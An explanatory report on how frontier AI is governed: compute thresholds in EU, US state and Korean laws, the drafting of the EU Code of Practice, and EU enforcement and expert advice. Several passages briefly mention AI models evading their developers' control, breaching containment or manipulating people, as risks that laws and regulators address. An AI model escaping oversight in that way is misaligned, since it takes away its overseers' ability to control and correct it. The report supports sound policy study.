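# How regulation, ethics review and multistakeholder collaboration have been combined to govern powerful AI

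## What are regulation, ethics review and stakeholder consultation, and why combine them?

AI governance consists of the laws, committees, standards and public promises that governments, companies and other organisations use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the recent work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. It is motivated by a worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions differ. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California enacted a law on frontier models in September 2025, and New York did so that December. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and Illinois has since passed a law modelled on California's.

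These places govern AI with more than legislation. Companies, researchers and civil society groups helped write many of the detailed rules, expert panels advised legislators, and in some countries an ethics committee must review certain projects before they go ahead.

### What each part can do

Regulation means binding rules, both the statutes that a legislature passes and the regulations that ministries issue under them. Its distinctive power is to compel and punish. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for instance, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. A statute also reaches companies that would rather not take part. New York's legislators gave this as their reason for acting. In the findings of the New York State Senate's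 *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, they acknowledge that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but object that not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information. Legislators are limited mainly by a lack of knowledge, since they know less about a given model than its developer does and write rules for cases they have not yet seen.

In ethics review, a committee examines a particular project and can approve it, require changes or refuse it. Ethics advice is weaker because an expert group makes general recommendations and does not decide individual cases. Either group may be called an "ethics board", but only a review committee can stop a project.

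Consultation brings in the people a rule will affect and those who understand its subject. It gives officials information and makes companies and citizens more willing to accept rules they had some part in making. A multistakeholder process is a fuller form of consultation, in which companies, researchers, civil society and public bodies all help shape the rules. South Korea's science ministry consulted industry, civic groups and experts on the decree that sets out the details of its AI Basic Act, then invited public comment on the draft until 22 December 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. The Act also guarantees a voice in policymaking to people who have difficulty using AI products. In May 2026 the ministry proposed amending the decree to include job seekers, farmers, fishers and employees of small firms outside the capital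 region in this group, according to law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Consultation alone does not bind anyone, and the best-informed participants are often the companies with the most at stake.

### The institutional review board

Modern ethics review comes from medicine. In 1972 the American press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had left several hundred Black men with syphilis untreated for four decades. Congress responded by passing the National Research Act of 1974, which required institutions seeking federal health research money for work on human subjects to set up an institutional review board, a committee that would vet each study. The boards now apply criteria set out in a federal regulation, the Common Rule.

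In outline, a researcher sends the board a protocol that describes the study, its risks and how she will ask for consent. If the study needs full review, it goes before a board of at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone with no other tie to the institution. The board asks whether the risks are as low as a sound design allows and reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, whether the choice of subjects is fair, and whether the subjects will give informed consent. It can then approve the study, demand changes or refuse it, and it can suspend a study already under way. The institution's own officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has refused.

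In this combination of law and ethics review, the federal government writes the criteria and controls the funding, and a local committee that can understand the study applies the criteria to it. The law makes the committee's refusal binding.

Most development of AI models falls outside this arrangement. The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, but the companies that train frontier models pay for the training themselves. The rule also defines a "human subject" as a living person about whom a researcher gathers information by interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains. Text from the public web generally does not count as private, even if it names people. Finally, the rule defines "research" as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, a definition that fits product development awkwardly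 at best.

A deeper mismatch is that review boards protect the participants in a study, whereas the harms people fear from a frontier model would fall on strangers, perhaps long after training has ended. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge among the risks they weigh. So even if a board reviewed a frontier training run, it would have to leave out the main concern. Some AI work is ordinary human-subjects research, such as a trial of whether volunteers perform a laboratory task better with a chatbot's help, but training the model is not.

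### Four ways of joining the parts

*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a doctoral dissertation comparing governance frameworks, lists multistakeholder collaboration, ethics bodies and regulation as mechanisms of AI governance. Such a list does not show how the mechanisms connect. The four links below are a provisional classification, not an established scheme, and a real arrangement may contain more than one of them.

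- Law can require the review. China obliges organisations that do certain kinds of AI work to put it before an ethics committee, and sends listed kinds on to a second, government-organised review.
- Law can set a duty and leave the detail to a negotiated code or standard, an arrangement known as co-regulation. Providers of the most capable models can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.
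- Advice can feed into law. After California's governor vetoed an earlier bill he convened an expert working group, whose recommendations the next bill, SB 53, sought to implement, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly.
- Voluntary promises can stand in for law, as the safety frameworks of the large AI companies did in New York before the RAISE Act.

These links differ in who makes the final decision. When the law requires a review, the committee can refuse approval. A legislature can ignore an advisory panel's report, and the panel has no remedy. A company can usually withdraw a voluntary promise.

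### Why the laws count computing power instead of defining AGI

None of the five laws compared below makes a duty depend on whether a system is AGI. People disagree about what the term covers. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists a dozen terms for possible forms of advanced AI, including "strong AI", "human-level AI", "superintelligence" and AGI itself. A company threatened with a fine would dispute any of them. Timing is also a problem, because a developer has to know whether it owes a duty before it releases a model, but testers can judge the model's abilities only once it exists. The developer can estimate the amount of computation in a training run beforehand, and an outsider can later check the figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran.

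The unit is the floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on numbers that can include fractions. The laws' thresholds apply to the total number of operations in training, not the number per second. A common rule of thumb puts the total for a language model at about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Each token requires roughly two operations per parameter to run through the model and four more to calculate corrections to the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the European threshold and well under half the American one.

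The American state laws add further tests. California's SB 53 applies to models that are general in their output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and it counts computation from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Its heavier duties fall only on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also describes. New York and Illinois use definitions that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls "materially identical". For South Korea, the table follows the draft decree as given in Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. The decree took effect with the Act on 22 January 2026,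 according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

| Law | Training computation | Further test | Provision for revising the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ operations, which creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | The provider may argue against the presumption; the Commission may designate models below the line | The Commission can amend the threshold |
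| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | A state department advises the Legislature from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act, § 1420 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Yearly official report from 2028, with any recommended updates |
| Illinois, SB 315, Section 5 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Yearly official report from 2029, with any recommended updates |
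| South Korea, draft enforcement decree, Article 23(1) | At least 10²⁶ | The system must also meet criteria that the science minister announces | The minister sets those criteria by public notice |

Officials' discretion over which models are covered varies by place. In the EU, the numerical threshold is a starting point, and the Commission can bring in a model that falls below it. In South Korea, a system must meet the minister's criteria as well as the threshold, so the criteria can only exclude systems. The three American states give officials no such discretion over individual models.

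In New York and Illinois, computing power determines only who has to look for catastrophic risks. Both states define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

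A compute threshold is an imperfect way to decide which AI models to regulate. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, rejects compute as a predictor of risk and recommends that the country's AI safety institute test systems after deployment instead. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need a further law. A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Only a handful now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The threshold can therefore cover models that have become ordinary while missing a small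 one that is dangerous.

A revenue threshold also leaves a gap, because a new company with ample investment and few customers could train a frontier model and still escape the heavier duties. For these reasons, the revision provisions in the table are important. They are also one way that expert advice and consultation enter the statutes. Under SB 53, for example, the advisory department must consider scientific literature, standards and stakeholder engagement, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

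### The case for combining, and the case against

The main argument for combining the three is that each makes up for a weakness in the others. Walter (2024), in *Managing the race to the moon*, observes that AI changes faster than legislatures can act and that companies racing one another may put safety second. These are reasons not to leave governance to either lawmakers or industry alone. He proposes a network that combines government authority with industry expertise to produce what he calls "dynamic laws", rules that change as the technology does. He also wants a wide range of stakeholders involved, partly so that the public will trust the result. Walter offers the network as a heuristic for others to develop, and he explains why the parts need each other better than he explains who should decide when they disagree. Ethics review would add a judgment on an individual project before it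 starts, which even a fast-changing law cannot supply.

The Illinois statute shows how the parts can work together. The company writes the safety framework because it knows its models best. From 2028, an independent auditor with no financial interest in the company will check each year whether it has complied. If it has not, the state attorney general can seek a penalty.

Critics of such arrangements worry first that they make it unclear who is responsible. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands", in which it becomes hard to hold any one official to account for a decision that many contributed to. After an accident, a developer that followed a code drafted by experts and accepted by a regulator can argue that the experts and the regulator share responsibility. The objection is weaker for the institutional review board, a single named body that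 holds the veto, and strongest for loose arrangements in which many parties advise but none has the authority to decide.

A more practical complaint is that review and consultation cause delay. The legal scholar Carl Schneider argued in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that review boards slow down valuable research and do more harm than good. In AI, the harm may instead come from delaying regulation, because models improve while officials consult. Wisor, a commentator in Capitol News Illinois' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, said model capabilities double every four months. If that loose figure is roughly right, they double three times during a year of consultation. California took about a year to get from the veto of its first bill to the signing of SB 53, and the expert group did its work in between. It is less clear whether the group delayed regulation by a year, since the earlier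 bill had already failed.

The most serious charge is capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and consultation gives them a regular opportunity to do so. American state laws provide some evidence of this. Illinois lawmakers sought a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. New York cut the maximum penalty for a first violation of its RAISE Act from $10 million to $1 million when it brought the Act closer to California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's SB 53 prescribes no particular standard for a company's safety plan, so the developer largely sets the standard that the state then holds it to.

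A rule can suit industry without industry having captured the rule-makers. Uniform definitions spare companies from meeting three different tests, but they also make the laws easier to enforce. Despite the lobbying, Illinois added a yearly outside audit that New York's amended Act does not require. The Korean case is harder to interpret. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, accuses the government of drawing its rules to reach as few firms as possible. ITIF objects to the same statute's extensive self-assessment and paperwork, and would replace them with measurable results. Both could be right if the law requires a lot of paperwork from the firms it covers but covers very few of the developers whose models prompted the concern.

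## How was the EU's code for the most capable models written, and what did consultation change?

Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models between October 2024 and July 2025, taking comments from about a thousand participants. They published three drafts before the final version and explained some of their changes, so outsiders can see where consultation changed the rules and, in part, who asked for the changes.

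### Why the Act relies on a negotiated code

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, inform the companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. These providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or what result should stop a release.

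For most regulated products, European standards bodies supply this kind of detail. They write a harmonised standard at the European Commission's request, and the law presumes that a company following the standard complies. Laura Caroli's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why legislators did not take this route for general-purpose models. AI safety was a young field, only a handful of models crossed the Act's computing threshold, and few companies had established practices that a standards body could write down. The duties would also apply twelve months after the Act entered into force, much less time than standardisation takes. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) therefore describes the code as "a bridge until the adoption of harmonised EU standards".

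*Article 56* sets out the procedure. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, organises the drafting. The office and a board of member states' representatives then assess whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission may also give the code "general validity" throughout the EU by an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the detail of a law. Codes had to be ready by 2 May 2025. If no code was finished by 2 August 2025, or the AI Office judged the code inadequate, the Commission could impose its own common rules.

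This fallback power probably affected the bargaining on both sides. Providers had a reason to take part because the Commission could otherwise write the rules alone. The experts needed a text that providers would sign, because signing is voluntary. If the leading companies had all refused, the AI Office would have had to assess each company's compliance separately, or the Commission would have had to write the rules itself.

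### How the drafting worked

According to CSIS, the AI Office first planned to draft the code in private but opened the process after public and political pressure. It invited participants at the end of July 2024 and ran a consultation that drew 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended an online opening meeting on 30 September, as the Commission reported in *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

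According to CSIS, individual experts and academics made up more than two-thirds of the participants, industry 21 per cent and model providers 4 per cent. If those categories do not overlap, at most about 8 per cent were left for everyone else, including civil society organisations. Headcounts are a poor measure of influence, however, because a provider with one seat may have the support of a legal department, while an academic may have signed up out of curiosity.

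The AI Office appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs from among independent experts who had applied. It required them to have no financial interest in the outcome, and it also considered expertise, gender and geography. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Participants could comment on the text, but the chairs decided what went into it. They led four working groups:

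- transparency and copyright, for all general-purpose models;
- assessment of systemic risks;
- technical measures against those risks;
- governance inside the companies.

The last three groups dealt only with models that carry systemic risk.

Providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared, and the fourth round was scheduled for late March 2025, according to the timeline in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The Commission promised all participants high-level minutes.

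Each draft opened a new round of written comments and meetings. The European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), the form used in the first round, told participants that the final code should reflect their submissions "as far as possible". It received 354 responses. After the second draft, the working groups met in the week of 13 January 2025, workshops for providers followed the next week, and the round ended with a plenary on 27 January.

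| Version | Published | Deadline for written comments | Top-level commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 22 (then called "measures") |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 21 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 18 |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None | 12 |

Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft and four weeks, over Christmas and New Year, to comment on the second. These short deadlines were easier to meet for companies with policy staff in Brussels than for small charities or academics with other jobs.

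The number of commitments fell partly because the chairs merged overlapping ones. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) described the draft as more streamlined and said that it opened the last drafting round. The chairs published no further draft for four months, then delivered the final text ten weeks after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the duties began to apply. The wider public therefore had no chance to comment on changes made after March.

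### The duty to use outside evaluators

The provisions on outside evaluators show most clearly how the code's text changed. Article 55 of the AI Act requires a provider to evaluate its model but does not specify who should do the testing. Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions both internal and independent external testing. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself.

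The chairs' first draft contained a broad commitment that signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of any model with systemic risk. The AI Office or private organisations could do the testing. *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, a report from the technology news site The Decoder, pointed out that the Act itself did not provide for such external audits. The chairs also had doubts, and asked participants when outside assessment would be unnecessary or counterproductive, who would be a suitable evaluator, and how the code should allow for the immaturity of the evaluation industry.

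Responses to the consultation were divided over external testing. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs reported that providers thought there were too few evaluators and that the tests could be unnecessary and onerous, and feared "a de facto pre-approval regime". Other stakeholders wanted the code to require sufficient external testing before release. Every group asked for a clearer account of who was qualified to do the testing.

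The fear of pre-approval had some basis in the first draft. Under a separate clause, each company was to set out when outsiders such as the AI Office would have input into its decisions to develop or release a model, or would have to authorise them. A company could have answered "never", but the clause allowed for an outside body that could refuse, as an ethics review committee can.

In December the chairs replaced the general commitment with a conditional one, using a decision tree to set out when a particular systemic risk called for outside assessment. If a company searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor, it could rely on its own assessment and justify this in its Model Report, where it explains to the AI Office why the model is safe enough to release. The chairs defined a qualified assessor as one with expertise in the risk, technical skill where relevant, adequate information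 security and sufficient independence from the company. A company could reject an assessor's conclusions if it recorded the disagreement in the report.

The third draft kept outside assessment as a separate commitment, while the final code places it in an appendix on model evaluation. As the encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes, Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators in addition to the company's own tests, with two exemptions. These apply when the model is "similarly safe" to another whose risks are already understood, or when the company has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

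The rule on outside evaluation was a compromise between some providers, who had asked for a voluntary arrangement, and civil society, which wanted compulsory testing of every model. Outside evaluators can criticise a release but cannot prevent it, which was the point that mattered most to providers. The rule's strength also depends on how many evaluators there are, because companies will find the second exemption harder to justify as the evaluation industry grows.

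### Other changes between the drafts

The deadline for the Model Report also moved later during drafting. In the first draft, companies would send the report to the AI Office "ahead of the decisions" it concerned, in particular before putting a new model on the market. The second draft required it only by the time of release and encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier. The chairs attributed this change to providers' worry that submitting a report might imply a need for approval. The final code allows a company acting in good faith to deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release if it sends an interim version first. If the AI Office receives a report on the day of release, it can order a correction later but cannot question the decision before the public has the model.

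Some respondents objected to a requirement that the report match the internal documents a company used to make its decision. They argued that company lawyers might then insist on approving risk research before staff could begin it. The chairs accepted that the rule could discourage candid research and asked only for the reasoning behind the decision. This seems an improvement in one respect, but officials may now read a more polished account than the company's executives did.

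The second draft also weakened the text on near-misses, events that almost became serious incidents. The first draft had companies set up processes to report them, while the second only encouraged reporting. The chairs said they made this change to resolve an inconsistency in their own text, and did not attribute it to providers.

Consultation also made some provisions stricter or more detailed. Few respondents objected to independent research on models after release, and the chairs responded by spelling out protections for the researchers. Companies with closed models would have to offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish evaluators who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. One suggested measure of success was access within 30 days of a formal request. A range of stakeholders asked for the code to restate the main protections for whistleblowers, and the second draft listed them,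 including an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months. An EU directive from 2019 already contained these duties, so the list required little new of companies.

These changes suggest that providers were most successful in resisting external control over a release. They had less reason to resist protections that applied afterwards or that existing law already required. The evidence comes mainly from the chairs' own explanations, which refer to "providers", "respondents" and "stakeholders" without naming organisations, so it cannot be used to trace a sentence in the code to a particular company's submission. The chairs may also sometimes have accepted a provider's argument because it was right.

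### Complaints about access and fundamental rights

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, published the most detailed complaint about access, the report *Coded for privileged access*. They contrasted the providers' dedicated workshops with the large online meetings open to civil society, where participants often had to submit questions through a polling tool and vote for those they wanted answered. Caroli, writing for CSIS, had predicted in November 2024 that the frank exchanges would take place in the provider workshops, leaving the other groups "potentially less relevant".

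The Commission defended the workshops by saying that providers are the code's "main addressees". It said that providers attended them in addition to the plenary, and that all participants could comment during working group meetings or in writing within two weeks. There is a practical case for the workshops, because only the companies that train frontier models know whether a proposed test would take a day or a month, and they must carry it out.

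That justifies separate meetings but not confidential ones. A civil society group could learn from high-level minutes under the Chatham House rule which subjects came up, but not which company had called a measure unworkable or what evidence it had given. To rebut the claim, the group would have had to guess at it. The Commission could have asked providers to put their technical objections in writing and then published them with trade secrets removed.

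Civil society also objected to the treatment of fundamental rights. In the first draft, signatories had to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Adding others, such as mass surveillance, was optional. The second draft kept discrimination on the main list, except where it involved intentional misuse, and put privacy infringements and sexual abuse material on a further list of risks that companies would have to consider. The third draft dropped discrimination from the main list. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that this draft made it voluntary to assess many risks to rights and democracy.

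The chairs had said in December that they wanted a clear list of selected risks for immediate attention, with flexibility to add more as evidence developed. The final code follows that approach, with a compulsory list of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies must still consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but they have more freedom to conclude that a particular model poses no such risk.

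The parliamentarians' objection has a firm legal basis, because the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes negative effects on fundamental rights. One argument for the narrower list is that discrimination usually arises in a particular use, such as sorting job applications, and other parts of the Act regulate many of those uses directly. But a flaw in one model can spread to every product built on it, and the company that trained the model is best placed to find it.

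### Did the code go beyond the Act?

Industry complained mainly that the chairs had added duties the legislature never adopted. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, objected in March 2025 that the third draft still contained external risk assessments. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July that the final code went far beyond the Act's scope and created legal uncertainty. Meta refused to sign the code, which it regarded as a brake on innovation, and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Euronews (2025) reported.

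In the second draft, the chairs answered that their conditional rule on outside evaluators followed Recital 114. This is only partly convincing, because the recital allows internal or external testing, as appropriate, while the code makes external testing the normal case. However, Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and experts may reasonably conclude that a company's tests of its own dangerous product fall short of this if nobody outside the company has repeated them.

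Companies do not have to sign the code, but it still matters to those that refuse. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects a non-signatory to explain how its measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code. Officials can therefore use the code as a baseline for questioning companies that have not signed it. A company that rejects outside evaluators, for example, may still have to explain why its own approach is adequate.

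### Who signed and what signing gives them

The Commission announced the first 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, according to Euronews. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories. The large companies were all still on it, and so was Anthropic. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list.

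Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In a statement quoted in Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*, it called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an "over-reach". xAI must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. By signing the safety chapter, it accepted the rule on outside evaluators despite its strong objections to other parts of the code.

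Providers that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, and the European Commission and the member states' board have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. The Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Other providers must report their own measures, and may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. When it sets a fine, the Commission must also take into account any commitments the provider made under the code.

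Following the code gives a provider a weaker benefit than following a harmonised standard would. The encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that EU regulators will assume that a provider following the code meets the corresponding requirements. The chairs were more cautious in the preambles to their first two drafts, writing that adherence was not "conclusive evidence of compliance". CSIS explains that the law reserves the formal presumption of compliance for harmonised standards. A signatory can expect the AI Office to assume at first that it complies, but the Office may still find that it has broken the Act.

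A signatory may withdraw from the code at any time but must still comply with the Act. The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years, and each company decides whether to sign an updated version. The office told companies at the outset that it would not necessarily treat incomplete implementation as a breach, because they had received the final text only weeks before the duties applied.

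Decisions about what the code requires in practice continued well after the thousand participants finished their work. Signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the text consistently, but much of the text still needs interpretation. Commitment 8, for example, requires companies to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. In October 2026 the European Commission published a legal analysis of this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, with a detailed checklist for companies. It concentrates on the assignment of responsibilities because "the need for clarification is greatest here".

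### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission's powers to enforce them on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In serious cases it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, enforcement begins in August 2027.

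The chairs kept out of the code any power to stop a model, but the law gives that power to the AI Office, which can use it once it has grounds to act. Outside evaluators have no comparable power, and providers do not need approval before releasing a model.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that officials prefer to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and will use formal powers where dialogue is not enough. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. These channels could matter a good deal, because a regulator that relies on dialogue otherwise hears mainly from the company it supervises.

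The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to be ready. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

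According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent two sets of requests. One concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It went to companies including developers of some of the world's most advanced models, though the Commission has not named them. The question that had divided participants in 2024 was thus among the first that the AI Office raised with its new powers. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal dialogue with the AI Office. The office asked them for those summaries and for an account of how they comply with EU copyright rules.

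The Arabic-language news site Arab48 reports in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It says the replies concerned safety and security, which does not fit Mondaq's account. Mondaq's account is more plausible, because only a few companies make models that carry systemic risk. A request does not establish wrongdoing, as Arab48 also notes. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control, and that the AI Office draws on advice from a scientific panel of 60 experts.

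The AI Office may not have enough staff to use those tools. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The code adds to the office's work because officials must read long company reports and judge whether claimed exemptions are justified. If they lack the time or expertise to challenge a company's reasons for not using an outside evaluator, that exemption could become routine.

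## Who gives scientific and ethical advice under the EU AI Act, and with what effect?

The AI Act created a scientific panel and an advisory forum to give the AI Office outside advice, which can make up for some of the expertise it lacks. The European Commission also has a standing ethics committee, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which predates the Act and has no role under it. None of these bodies can block a model. The panel comes closest, because it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", and the office must then decide whether to act. The forum gives opinions when officials ask for them. The ethics group can choose its own subjects, but the Act does not oblige anyone to follow its recommendations.

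### The scientific panel

The Commission appointed the scientific panel on 1 June 2026, two months before the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect. Applications had closed the previous September, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms, and requires at least four-fifths to be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The Commission's published list shows all 60 seats filled, with 11 members from other countries, one fewer than the limit allows. Most members work in academia. They include Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the Code of Practice. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

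During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They may have worked for one in the past, so Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, can serve. A stricter rule would have excluded many of the people who know how frontier developers work. The Commission publishes each member's declaration of interests.

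The panel is less independent of the Commission, which appoints its members and its chair. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre run its secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. These ties could matter if the experts wanted to press the AI Office to act against a company and officials were reluctant, but they hardly matter when the office wants technical help.

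So far the panel has mainly helped the AI Office with work already under way. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping their developers' control, then contributed questions to the office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked both companies to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. At its regular meeting on 23 November, the panel was still deciding the scope of its first projects, on subjects such as evaluations, cyber risk and manipulation.

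### How a qualified alert works

The Act and the implementing regulation together set out this procedure:

1. Members of the panel may start preparing an alert on their own initiative. If at least three of them ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with outside stakeholders.
2. The panel cannot demand documents from a company. A rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, may ask the AI Office to obtain them if at least a third of the members agree, which means 20 of the present 60. The office may refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, but it must give reasons.
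3. The panel needs one of two grounds under Article 90. Either it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses "a concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or it suspects that the model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, for example because of its capabilities.
4. At least a simple majority of the members, now 31, must vote for the alert. It has to give a contact point for the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons.
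5. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide what to do. After informing the board of member states' representatives, it may request information, evaluate the model or use its powers to require changes. The Commission may also designate the model as one with systemic risk, which brings the duties in Article 55. If the office decides against using its investigative or corrective powers, it closes the alert.

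Two weeks is a short deadline for a public authority, but the period does not start until the office has received any further information it asks for. The office must explain why it has refused a request for documents, but the regulation does not require it to explain why it has closed an alert, so the experts could learn that officials disagreed with them without being told the reason.

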